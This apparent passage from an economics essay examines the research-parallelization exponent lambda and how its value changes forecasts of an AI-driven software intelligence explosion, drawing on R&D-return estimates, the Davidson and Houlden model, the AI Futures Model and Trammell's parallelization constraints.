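The elasticity of substitution affects how much lambda matters. Suppose AI systems fully replace human researchers while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. If labour and computing power are substitutes, runaway progress requires lambda to exceed beta. If the elasticity is exactly 1, alpha times lambda must exceed beta. In that case, with a lambda of 0.4 and an alpha of one third, 1 percent more researchers would speed up progress by only 0.13 percent. If the two are complements, runaway progress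 requires a negative beta, whatever the value of lambda. A negative beta means that improvements become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Inputs other than computing power for experiments could also run short. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also consider shortages of human labour, of computing power for running AI systems and training new ones, and of data. If any of these became scarce during a rapid expansion, adding automated researchers would speed up progress less than a lambda estimated from balanced growth in all inputs suggests.

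Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of historical data. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. This would measure the effect of computing power on a researcher's output, but not how much output is lost when more people work on the same problem at once. Measuring that loss would require varying the size of the whole research effort, for instance by assigning different numbers of AI agents to the same problem.

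## The values that economists and AI forecasters assume

Most people who model research assume a value for lambda instead of estimating it. These values range from 0.2 to 1. Growth economists often choose 1, because the choice hardly affects the answers to many of their questions. Forecasters of AI progress, whose answers do depend on lambda, choose lower values, largely by judgement.

### Working back from the return to research

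Economists can estimate lambda indirectly from the return that society earns on research spending. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) works out how the two are related.

Suppose a country spends a share s of its output on research and raises that spending by 1 percent. The increase costs 0.01 × s of output. New ideas arrive faster by lambda percent, which adds 0.01 × lambda × g_A to productivity, where g_A is the growth rate of TFP. Dividing the gain by the cost gives:

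return = lambda × g_A / s

Jones and Williams show that this is approximately what economists estimate when they regress productivity growth on research spending as a share of output. They do not assign lambda a value, but the formula can be solved for it: lambda equals the return times s, divided by g_A.

They list six studies of research by industries in the United States and elsewhere. The estimated return on an industry's own research ranges from 17 to 34 percent and averages about 28 percent. Three of the studies also count the gains to industries that buy the improved products, which brings the total return to between 71 and 107 percent. The table converts these returns into values of lambda, based on postwar American TFP growth of 1.41 percent a year and an assumed research share of 2.5 percent of output.

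| Estimate | Return | Implied lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Own industry, lowest | 17% | 0.3 |
| Own industry, average | 28% | 0.5 |
| Own industry, highest | 34% | 0.6 |
| Including buyers' gains, lowest | 71% | 1.3 |
| Including buyers' gains, highest | 107% | 1.9 |

Lambda describes the technology of the whole economy, so the returns that include buyers' gains should be the relevant ones. But they imply values well above 1, which are hard to believe. The values are likely this high partly because of reverse causation, which can inflate these estimates as it can those from patents. Errors in the inputs would also change the results. For example, if half of TFP growth came from sources other than measured research, every value in the last column would double.

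A lambda of 0.2 would imply a return of about 11 percent, which is below all six estimates but within one standard error of the lowest. This evidence therefore points to a higher lambda than the patent studies do, but it depends on a guess about how much of productivity growth comes from research.

### Why economists could leave the value open

Jones and Williams did not need a value because they wanted to know whether rich countries do too little research, and lambda barely affects the answer. The regressions miss two effects. New ideas make later research easier or harder, and the cost of producing an idea changes over time. On a balanced growth path, the two effects nearly cancel:

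true return = estimated return + (1 − lambda) × growth rate of output

If output grows by 3 percent a year and the estimated return is 30 percent, the true return lies between 30 and 33 percent for any lambda from 0 to 1. Jones and Williams compare this with a 7 percent return on ordinary capital and conclude that the best level of research spending is at least four times the actual level. In the journal version (1998), they conclude that it is two to four times the actual level or more.

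The choice matters more to someone who starts from an assumed lambda instead of an estimated return. With the inputs used in the table, a lambda of 1 gives a true return of 56 percent, while a lambda of 0.2 gives about 14 percent. With the lower return, research would still be worth expanding at an interest rate of 7 percent, but not at 15 percent.

Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which research can be duplicated, knowledge spills over, new products tend to displace old ones, and inventors can't capture all the benefits of their work. The model economy typically does too little research, with exceptions only when duplication is strong and the real interest rate is high.

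Other growth economists, including Romer, Bloom and colleagues, and Roodman, set lambda to 1. This does little harm for questions about long-run growth, but a forecaster who used the same value would conclude that a 900-fold rise in research effort makes progress 900 times as fast.

### What AI forecasters choose

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff covers spending on AI, progress in hardware and software, and the gradual automation of research. Davidson calls lambda the "R&D parallelization penalty" and gives a best guess of 0.7. The model raises research output in hardware and in software to this power before adding it to the cumulative total, so doubling a year's research multiplies the amount added by about 1.6.

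Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a lambda of 0.6. They refer readers to the 2023 model's discussion of the penalty but write that they are "not aware of good evidence" about its value. They also cite Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis as a source on stepping on toes but do not adopt its average of 0.2.

Their simulations vary the product of alpha and lambda, not lambda itself. They set alpha, labour's share of research effort, to 0.5, and their central value for the product is 0.3, which corresponds to a lambda of 0.6. They draw the product from values between 0.15 and 0.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With alpha at 0.5, lambda then ranges from 0.3 to 1.2, with about a fifth of the draws below 0.4 and about an eighth above 1. A lambda of 0.2 falls outside the range unless labour's share is at least three quarters.

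Davidson and Houlden draw this product independently of the returns to cognitive labour, which they call r and put at 1.2 in their central case. They consider the objection that a modeller should draw lambda and beta instead, because those are more fundamental. They answer that the best evidence concerns the ratio of lambda to beta, so if lambda is high, beta must be high as well to match observed growth. This is a good defence if past progress was steady. But if software progress was speeding up, the same data imply a higher ratio at a low lambda than at a high one, and independent draws miss that connection.

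The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that earlier published the AI 2027 forecasts, predicts when AI systems will fully automate coding and when they will far surpass the best human experts. Its default exponent on parallel coding labour is about 0.5, so an AI assistant equivalent to having 1.8 times as many programmers speeds up coding by a factor of about 1.34.

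Davidson also proposed a lower value in a forum discussion before his report with Houlden appeared, writing that he would now use a median of about 0.4. He added that little evidence constrained the parameter, and that he thought Tamay Besiroglu saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. It is unclear which evidence he meant. Besiroglu co-wrote both the survey of patent studies, which includes several estimates near 0.2, and the chess study, which gives 0.39. The report with Houlden then used 0.6, so Davidson worked with three different values in about two years.

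| Value | Who uses or suggests it | What the exponent applies to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Romer; Bloom and colleagues; Roodman | All research effort | Convenience for Romer; the wage correction for Bloom and colleagues |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | Research output in hardware and software | Best guess |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | Labour and computing power together, or parallel copies only | Judgement, with no good evidence known |
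| 0.5 | AI Futures Project | Parallel coding labour | Default setting |
| 0.4 | Davidson, in a forum comment | Not specified | Little evidence, with some support for values as low as 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Besiroglu and colleagues | Researchers, with capital separate | Consistent with their survey of patent studies |
| 0.2 | Besiroglu, according to Davidson | Not specified | "Some evidence" |

Another 0.4 in the same forum discussion is the share of computing power in research effort. One participant guessed that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly. Because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives computing power an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. For stepping on toes, the participant used the 0.7 from Davidson's 2023 model.

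Some questions about an intelligence explosion can be answered without assuming a value for lambda. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that make one another more productive, while higher output pays for more research. They derive the general result that growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. A modeller needs a separate value for lambda to predict when growth would explode or how fast.

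### Two versions of the penalty

The values in the table are not all comparable, because modellers apply the exponent to different things. Davidson and Houlden's report contains two versions. In its law of motion, lambda applies to the whole bundle of labour L and computing power C:

pace of progress = constant × (L^alpha × C^(1 − alpha))^lambda × A^(-beta)

In an example that estimates how much AI would initially speed up research, lambda applies only to the number of researchers working in parallel, N. Their thinking speed, v, counts in full:

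pace of progress = constant × (N^lambda × v)^alpha × C^(1 − alpha) × A^(-beta)

If only the number of copies, N, changes, doubling it multiplies the pace by 2 to the power alpha × lambda in both versions. The two versions give different results when researchers think faster or when computing power grows.

In the example, 30 equally capable AI copies replace each human researcher, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast. With alpha at 0.5 and lambda at 0.6, the extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, which multiply to about 15. Entering the change in the law of motion as 900 times as much labour gives a factor of only 7.7. The table repeats the calculation for other values of lambda.

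| Lambda | Speed-up if lambda applies to the whole bundle | Speed-up if lambda applies to parallel copies only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 times | 7.7 times |
| 0.4 | 3.9 times | 10.8 times |
| 0.6 | 7.7 times | 15 times |

A lambda of 0.2 in one version gives the same speed-up as a lambda of 0.6 in the other. Davidson and Houlden compare this result with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates. Their simulations then draw the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

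Each version has a drawback. A penalty on total research output reduces the gain from researchers working faster, even when no additional work happens in parallel. A participant in a forum discussion of the 2023 model raised this point with the example of an AI system that automates coding, so that the same number of researchers work twice as fast. A penalty on labour alone does not account for the computing power that is wasted, along with labour, when two groups unknowingly run the same experiment.

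Most empirical estimates are closer to the version in which lambda applies to the whole bundle of inputs, because a research budget pays for both staff and equipment. In the version where lambda applies only to parallel copies, doubling every input multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power (alpha × lambda + 1 − alpha). If alpha, labour's share, is 0.5, this exponent is at least 0.5 even when lambda is zero. Anyone who believes that AI progress rises with the total research budget to the power 0.2 must therefore reject either the parallel-copies version or a labour share of 0.5. The conflict is milder in ordinary research, where equipment is a small part of the cost. With a labour share of 0.9, an exponent of 0.2 on the whole budget corresponds to a lambda of about 0.11 on parallel researchers.

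The AI Futures Model applies its exponent of 0.5 only to parallel coding labour. It combines this labour with computing power for experiments, which has an exponent of 0.65, and treats the two as slight complements. It accounts for researchers' skill at choosing experiments separately. Doubling the number of programmers therefore speeds up the experiments by a factor of less than 2^0.5, and the speedup shrinks as computing power becomes the bottleneck.

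When a model has separate exponents for labour and computing power, its labour exponent is not directly comparable with lambda. For example, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses alpha for the diminishing returns to labour in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In the notation used here, that exponent is alpha × lambda, which combines labour's share with the loss from working in parallel. Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.4 is the same kind of exponent. The comparable number in Davidson and Houlden's report is 0.3, not 0.6, so Davidson and Houlden are more pessimistic than Besiroglu and colleagues about adding researchers while computing power stays fixed.

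The version also affects how modellers measure software. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as doubling the number of parallel copies. If lambda applies only to parallel copies, doubling the thinking speed of every copy is as useful as having 2^(1/lambda) times as many copies. This is about 3 times as many at a lambda of 0.6, nearly 6 times at 0.4 and 32 times at 0.2. A lower lambda therefore makes extra copies less useful, but it also makes each gain in speed count as a larger improvement in software. Someone who lowers lambda without redoing this conversion will understate how fast software improves in these units.

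### Arguments for low and high values

The best case for 0.2 starts from the patent studies, which average about that even though most of them cover fields that grew slowly enough to train new people. Lambda might be lower in AI research. A reviewer of Davidson's 2023 model argued for a much stronger penalty because AI is lucrative and important to national security, which leads companies and governments to pursue it in secret and repeat one another's work. The reviewer added that excitement about AI attracts investors who cannot tell good projects from bad ones.

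Another forum participant replied that many industries have secretive rivals and naive investors, and the reviewer accepted that these problems are not unique to AI. The participant conceded that excitement might waste more money in AI than elsewhere. But duplication between rivals has little bearing on a software intelligence explosion inside a single company, which is what Davidson and Houlden model. If rivalry accounts for much of the loss in the patent data, lambda within one company could be well above 0.2.

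A value of 0.4 is an appealing compromise. It is low enough to reflect the patent studies, but it allows for the errors that probably pull their average down. It also falls within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 implied by the own-industry returns in Jones and Williams's list. Davidson did not offer it as an estimate from any particular dataset.

The main objection to 0.4 in the forum discussion was a thought experiment. At this value, a thousand researchers of average skill at a company like OpenAI would achieve only as much as one such researcher working 16 times as fast. The participant who raised it found this implausible and placed 0.4 at about the 15th percentile of reasonable values. The single researcher would have to work four times as fast to match the thousand at 0.2, 63 times as fast at 0.6, and about 126 times as fast at 0.7.

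The intuition is reasonable, since sixteen years of work by one average researcher, even with the whole company's computing power, would probably not match a year of work by a thousand. But the comparison assumes that lambda applies only to parallel copies. If lambda applies to total research effort, including thinking speed, then faster thinking has the same diminishing returns as adding staff, and a lone researcher must work a thousand times as fast to match a thousand colleagues, whatever lambda is. The thought experiment is therefore evidence against a lambda of 0.2 or 0.4 in the example with 30 copies, but not in Davidson and Houlden's law of motion.

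## What changes if lambda is 0.2 rather than 0.4

Using a lambda of 0.2 rather than 0.4 can decide whether a model predicts an intelligence explosion or make little difference, depending on what else the forecaster has measured. If beta comes from independent data, halving lambda halves the returns to research. If the returns themselves come from data, halving lambda only changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. If the returns come from a trend that was already speeding up, the lower lambda makes an explosion more likely.

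### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software while computing power stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so cognitive labour is proportional to A, the level of software. Cognitive labour has a share alpha in research effort, so each doubling of software multiplies effort by 2^alpha and the pace of progress by 2^(alpha × lambda). Each doubling also uses up easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^beta. The law of motion becomes:

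g_A = constant × A^(alpha × lambda − beta)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which happens when the returns to cognitive labour, alpha × lambda / beta, exceed 1. With alpha at 0.5, lambda at 0.4 and beta at 0.1, the exponent is 0.1 and each doubling of software makes progress 7 percent faster. If beta is 0.3 instead, the exponent is −0.1 and software keeps improving, but each doubling makes progress 7 percent slower.

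When the exponent is positive, the equation predicts infinitely good software at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same condition for the case where alpha is 1, but argues that the equation leaves out the generation time, which is the time each round of the feedback loop takes. If each round takes at least some minimum time, software cannot become infinitely good at a finite date, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as in one of Ord's examples, where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. The dates of infinity in this section are therefore best read as a measure of how sharply a model accelerates.

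### The first jump

Full automation speeds up progress immediately, before any feedback takes effect. In Davidson and Houlden's example of 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, halving lambda from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces this initial speed-up by less than a third.

The loss is this small because, in this example, lambda applies only to the number of copies, and most of the gain comes from faster thinking. The table uses the same formula, with alpha at 0.5, for other ways of getting 900 times as much labour.

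| Source of the extra labour | Lambda = 0.2 | Lambda = 0.4 | Lambda = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 2.0 times | 3.9 times | 7.7 times |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 7.7 times | 10.8 times | 15 times |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 30 times | 30 times | 30 times |

A developer with a fixed stock of chips may have some choice between these rows, since the same computing power can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. A low lambda is a reason to run fewer, faster copies.

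Davidson and Houlden compare their result with the opinions of AI researchers. Five researchers who considered the same scenario gave answers that imply a tenfold speed-up of software progress when asked about the total, and a 28-fold one when asked about each source of improvement separately. Answers to another survey, about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, imply a 21-fold speed-up.

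Solving the formula for lambda turns these into estimates of 0.35, 0.96 and 0.79. All three are above 0.2, but they depend heavily on alpha. For the tenfold speed-up, lambda is 0.69 if alpha is 0.4 and 0.13 if alpha is 0.6. Since nobody knows alpha that precisely, the surveys are weak evidence about lambda.

Davidson and Houlden use a lower median jump of 8 in their simulations, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by the time research is fully automated. In their formula, a jump of 8 corresponds to a lambda of about 0.22. Their simulated jump is therefore close to what a lambda of 0.2 would imply, even though they set lambda to 0.6 elsewhere in the model.

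### Fixing the returns to cognitive labour

What happens after the jump depends on r, which here means the returns to cognitive labour. Davidson and Houlden get their central value of 1.2 by making a series of rough adjustments to an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. They double the estimate because more efficient training also allows more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because each new scale of hardware has made easy improvements available in the past. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. In their simulations, they draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction from the central value.

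Their model follows software one doubling at a time. Each doubling multiplies the time needed for the next one by:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is alpha × lambda, the percentage by which progress speeds up when parallel labour rises by 1 percent. Whatever p is, every doubling takes equally long if r is 1, because the exponent is then zero, and doublings get shorter if r is above 1. So for a given r, lambda doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

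Progress accelerates more slowly if lambda is lower. At an r of 2 and an alpha of 0.5, each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the last if lambda is 0.2, and 6.7 percent less if it is 0.4. All the doublings together, including the first, take about 29 times as long as the first at 0.2 and about 15 times as long at 0.4, at which point the model reaches infinity. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold jump in the speed of progress shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. The model then reaches infinity in 11 months at the lower lambda and in less than 6 months at the higher one.

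Ord's generation time would stop this process early. Suppose software can never double in less than a day. If r is 2, the pace of progress doubles once for every 10 doublings of software when lambda is 0.4, and once for every 20 when it is 0.2. Shortening the doubling time from 11 days to one therefore takes about 35 doublings at the higher lambda and 70 at the lower. With a low lambda, software reaches this speed limit later and is far more advanced by then, unless it has already reached a limit on how far it can improve.

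A finite milestone gives a more useful comparison than infinite progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. With computing power fixed, matching three years of recent AI progress therefore takes six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. The table applies their formula with an eightfold jump, an alpha of 0.5 and a constant r. Its figures are worked examples, not published results.

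| Returns to cognitive labour (r) | Months needed if lambda = 0.2 | Months needed if lambda = 0.4 | Months needed if lambda = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.2 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

If r is held fixed, lowering lambda from 0.4 to 0.2 makes progress both speed up and slow down more gradually. At the central r of 1.2, reaching the same point takes less than a month longer. When r is below 1, progress reaches that point sooner with the lower lambda, because a lower lambda at the same r implies a lower beta. Ideas then get harder to find more slowly, so progress fades more slowly after the jump.

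The table holds the jump at 8, which understates the effect of lambda if the jump also depends on it. With the example's jumps of 7.7 and 10.8, and an r of 1.2, three years of progress take about 8 months at a lambda of 0.2 and 5 months at 0.4. The difference is much larger if lambda applies to the whole bundle of labour and computing power, as it does in the report's law of motion. The jump is then only 2.0 or 3.9, and the same progress takes about 32 months at 0.2 and 14 months at 0.4. At 0.2, AI would progress only slightly faster than it has recently, even though an r above 1 means that progress is accelerating.

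Davidson and Houlden's own simulations also include a ceiling on software, set 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this ceiling. The table gives their results.

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They consider only the first significant figure meaningful. The ceiling is the most speculative input, since it rests on guesses about how much more efficient learning could be than in the human brain.

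Their charts show how the results change with the initial jump, r and the ceiling, but not with p. They describe p as less important than the other parameters, and the calculations above mostly support this. Depending on where r falls in their range, three years of progress could take under 5 months or well over a year, a bigger difference than lambda makes at any single r in the table.

One of their model variants accounts for the time needed to train each new generation of AI. As progress speeds up, developers have to use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs. The variant adds one to the number of software doublings needed for the pace of progress to double. At an r of 2.5, that number is about 8 if lambda is 0.4 and about 17 if it is 0.2, so one extra doubling matters less at the lower value. The variant hardly changes their results. Another variant, in which AI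 speeds up research gradually before full automation, raises the chance of ten years of progress within one year to 32 percent, but it also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

### Fixing beta instead

If beta is held fixed and r can vary, lambda determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If beta is 0.3 and research needs only cognitive labour, so that alpha is 1, then r is 0.67 when lambda is 0.2 and 1.33 when lambda is 0.4. Each doubling of software slows progress by about 7 percent when lambda is 0.2 and speeds it up by about 7 percent when lambda is 0.4.

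A reader can easily make Davidson and Houlden's software intelligence explosion seem to disappear by accident. Their central values correspond to an alpha of 0.5, a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. If the reader changes only lambda, r falls to 0.8 at a lambda of 0.4 and to 0.4 at 0.2. But the beta of 0.25 was, in effect, chosen to make r equal 1.2 when lambda is 0.6, and is not a measurement of how fast ideas get harder to find. To keep r at 1.2, beta has to fall to 0.17 at a lambda of 0.4 and to 0.08 at 0.2.

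The published values of beta for the American economy and for Stockfish also depend on the lambda each was estimated with. The lambda of 0.2 from patent studies comes from a separate meta-analysis, but there is no reason to expect the same value for AI software.

Even within AI, beta depends on how software is measured. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is about as useful as doubling the number of AI copies twice, because developers can use the extra efficiency to train a more capable model. If beta is 0.3 measured in training efficiency, it is therefore 0.15 measured in copies, which determine how much research AI systems can do. With alpha at 1, the returns are then 1.33 even at a lambda of 0.2.

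Researchers could measure beta without knowing lambda by holding research effort constant and measuring how much progress slows. If a laboratory kept the same staff and computing power while its software efficiency doubled, and its pace of progress fell by 20 percent, beta would be about 0.32 for any lambda, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. AI companies have not run a test like this. Their staff and computing power have both grown several-fold within a few years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more effort from any slowdown caused by harder ideas. Until somebody runs such a test, a claim that a lambda of 0.2 rules out an intelligence explosion probably depends on an estimate of beta that assumed a different lambda.

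### Inferring the returns from an unsteady trend

Most estimates of r for AI come from comparing two growth rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the growth of software efficiency with that of research effort, finds that efficiency has probably grown faster, and concludes that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this inference from historical growth rates the conventional model.

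If progress slows by a fraction d of itself each year, the earlier correction for unsteady progress brings lambda back in:

r = g_A / (g_E + d / lambda)

Suppose software grows by 30 percent a year, the number of researchers grows by 20 percent, and researchers are the only input. The ratio of software growth to researcher growth is 1.5, which suggests an explosion. The table shows what happens if the growth rate of software changes.

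| Trend in software's growth rate | r if lambda = 0.2 | r if lambda = 0.4 | r if lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing by 4 percent a year | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Steady | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Speeding up by 2 percent a year | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.67 |

In the top row, a lambda of 0.2 implies that progress will fizzle out, while 0.4 puts it exactly on the threshold. In the bottom row, the lower lambda gives the higher r. If adding researchers did little to speed up progress, and progress sped up anyway, then ideas cannot have been getting much harder to find. Automated research would face the same slow increase in difficulty.

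A slowdown of 4 percent a year would lower software growth from 30 percent a year to about 26.5 percent after three years, and existing data could easily miss a change that small. Forethought cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. When the average doubling time is this uncertain, researchers are unlikely to detect a gradual change in it.

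A low lambda magnifies this uncertainty, as it does in the American data. In this example, if we don't know whether progress was slowing by 2 percent a year or speeding up by 2 percent, r could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2 at a lambda of 0.4, and anywhere from 1 to 3 at a lambda of 0.2.

### Forecasts from larger models

Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff provides one of the few published tests of lambda. Lowering lambda from the model's best guess of 0.7 to 0.1 adds about five years to its timeline. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 is a third of that change, so it would probably add less. Growing spending on chips also keeps AI advancing in this model, even when extra research effort achieves little.

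In Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research sectors, growth can explode even if no single sector has returns above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of software leads to 0.8 of a further doubling through automated software research. Growth from this loop alone slows over time. But if each doubling of software also produces 0.3 doublings in hardware, and each doubling of hardware produces 0.8 doublings in software, the effect through hardware adds 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8). The total is then 1.04, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

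In their simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

As in the one-sector model, lambda affects both whether growth explodes and when. Whether it explodes depends on the ratio of lambda to beta in each sector, so a change in lambda that leaves those ratios the same changes only the date. In the law of motion, halving both lambda and beta in every sector doubles the time to the singularity, for example from six years to twelve, provided that growth starts at the same rates and nothing outside the loops is growing. If the betas stayed the same, halving lambda would halve every return to research, and the loops in the example above would no longer come close to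 1.

### Whether the feedback loop is already self-sustaining

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so forecasters can try to estimate how strong this feedback loop is today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become more efficient. If the product exceeds 1, progress would keep accelerating even without growth in human labour or computing power.

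They set the returns to research to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the third quantity at about 6.5. For the loop to be self-sustaining, the remaining quantity must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that an AI model scoring one point higher on the index must make AI research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

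Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the staff probably overestimate the gain. Research also needs inputs other than labour, so total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI, for instance, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

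Lambda affects this conclusion only through the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth ratio to estimate these returns, and leave measuring them when progress is unsteady to future work. Under the correction used above, if the growth rate of efficiency were itself rising by 10 percent a year, the returns to research would be 1.3 at a lambda of 0.4 and 1.8 at 0.2. The threshold would fall from 15 percent per point to about 12 percent at 0.4 and to between 8 and 9 percent at 0.2, the latter roughly equal to the estimated gain. If the growth rate were falling by 10 percent a year, the threshold would rise to about 19 percent at 0.4 and 22 percent at 0.2.

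The choice of efficiency estimate matters at least as much. The threefold yearly gain covers only the main training run of language models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two estimates for all the software that goes into an AI system, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold between 7 and 8 percent, slightly below the estimated gain of 9 percent. Efficiency is also the main unknown in Tadepalli's simulations. Learning its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in them, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

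## Whether a constant lambda can be extrapolated to millions of AI researchers

The forecasts described so far apply one exponent to research efforts of every size. If lambda is 0.4, going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 makes progress 32 percent faster, and so does going from 10 million to 20 million. But the data behind lambda come from much smaller increases than full automation could bring. American research effort took seven decades to grow 23-fold, while full automation could multiply a single AI company's research workforce several thousandfold.

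*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how large the AI research workforce might be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and the paper's range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as current ones.

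For a company with 2,000 human researchers, 20 million would be a 10,000-fold increase. Leaving aside shortages of computing power for experiments, a constant lambda of 0.2 implies that progress becomes about 6 times faster, and a lambda of 0.4 implies 40 times. The same paper uses a lambda of 1.40 to model the feedback loop after automation, which is the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields. The paper does not apply this value to the 10,000-fold increase, but doing so would make progress 400,000 times faster, so a year's progress would take about 80 seconds. According to the paper's supplement, these models may fail for very large amounts of research labour, because economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year.

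### Why today's tools might limit useful effort

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the extrapolation is implausible. He reasons that a country that doubles its labour, machines and land can at least double its output of goods, but a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and recombine the results.

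A lambda below 1 already allows for some difficulty in doing research in parallel. But with any positive lambda, the law of motion lets progress reach any speed if enough people work on it. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests in parallel, but somebody would have to build it first. Trammell concludes that current tools limit how much research effort is useful now, and that better tools can raise that limit.

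A constant lambda can greatly overstate the speed-up from adding researchers when some steps must be done in sequence. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, to science. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole project goes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times as fast, which can never exceed 1 / (1 − f). Suppose researchers can share out 80 percent of a project perfectly and have to do the rest in sequence. Ten times the staff will finish it 3.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a lambda of 0.55. If lambda stayed at that value, a thousand times the staff would give a 46-fold speed-up, but under Amdahl's law it is just under 5.

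Trammell argues that a company could not avoid the problem by buying enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and the results of earlier ones inform the choice. Each training run is also a long chain of calculations that depend on one another, so shortening it takes better technology, such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about computation, using complexity theory to identify problems that require sequential steps, which no amount of parallel hardware can efficiently replace.

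### The scarcer of two inputs

Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology". One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a project use more computing power at once by coordinating many AI agents. In his model, effective research effort equals raw effort or the amount that parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. Writing P for the second amount, the law of motion becomes:

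g_A = theta × min(E, P)^lambda × A^(-beta)

Lambda stays the same until research effort reaches the ceiling, P, after which extra researchers add nothing and lambda is effectively zero. If P is 50 times today's effort and lambda is 0.4, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 4.8 times faster, compared with 15.8 times without the ceiling. In a real research programme, the gains from adding researchers would probably taper off more gradually.

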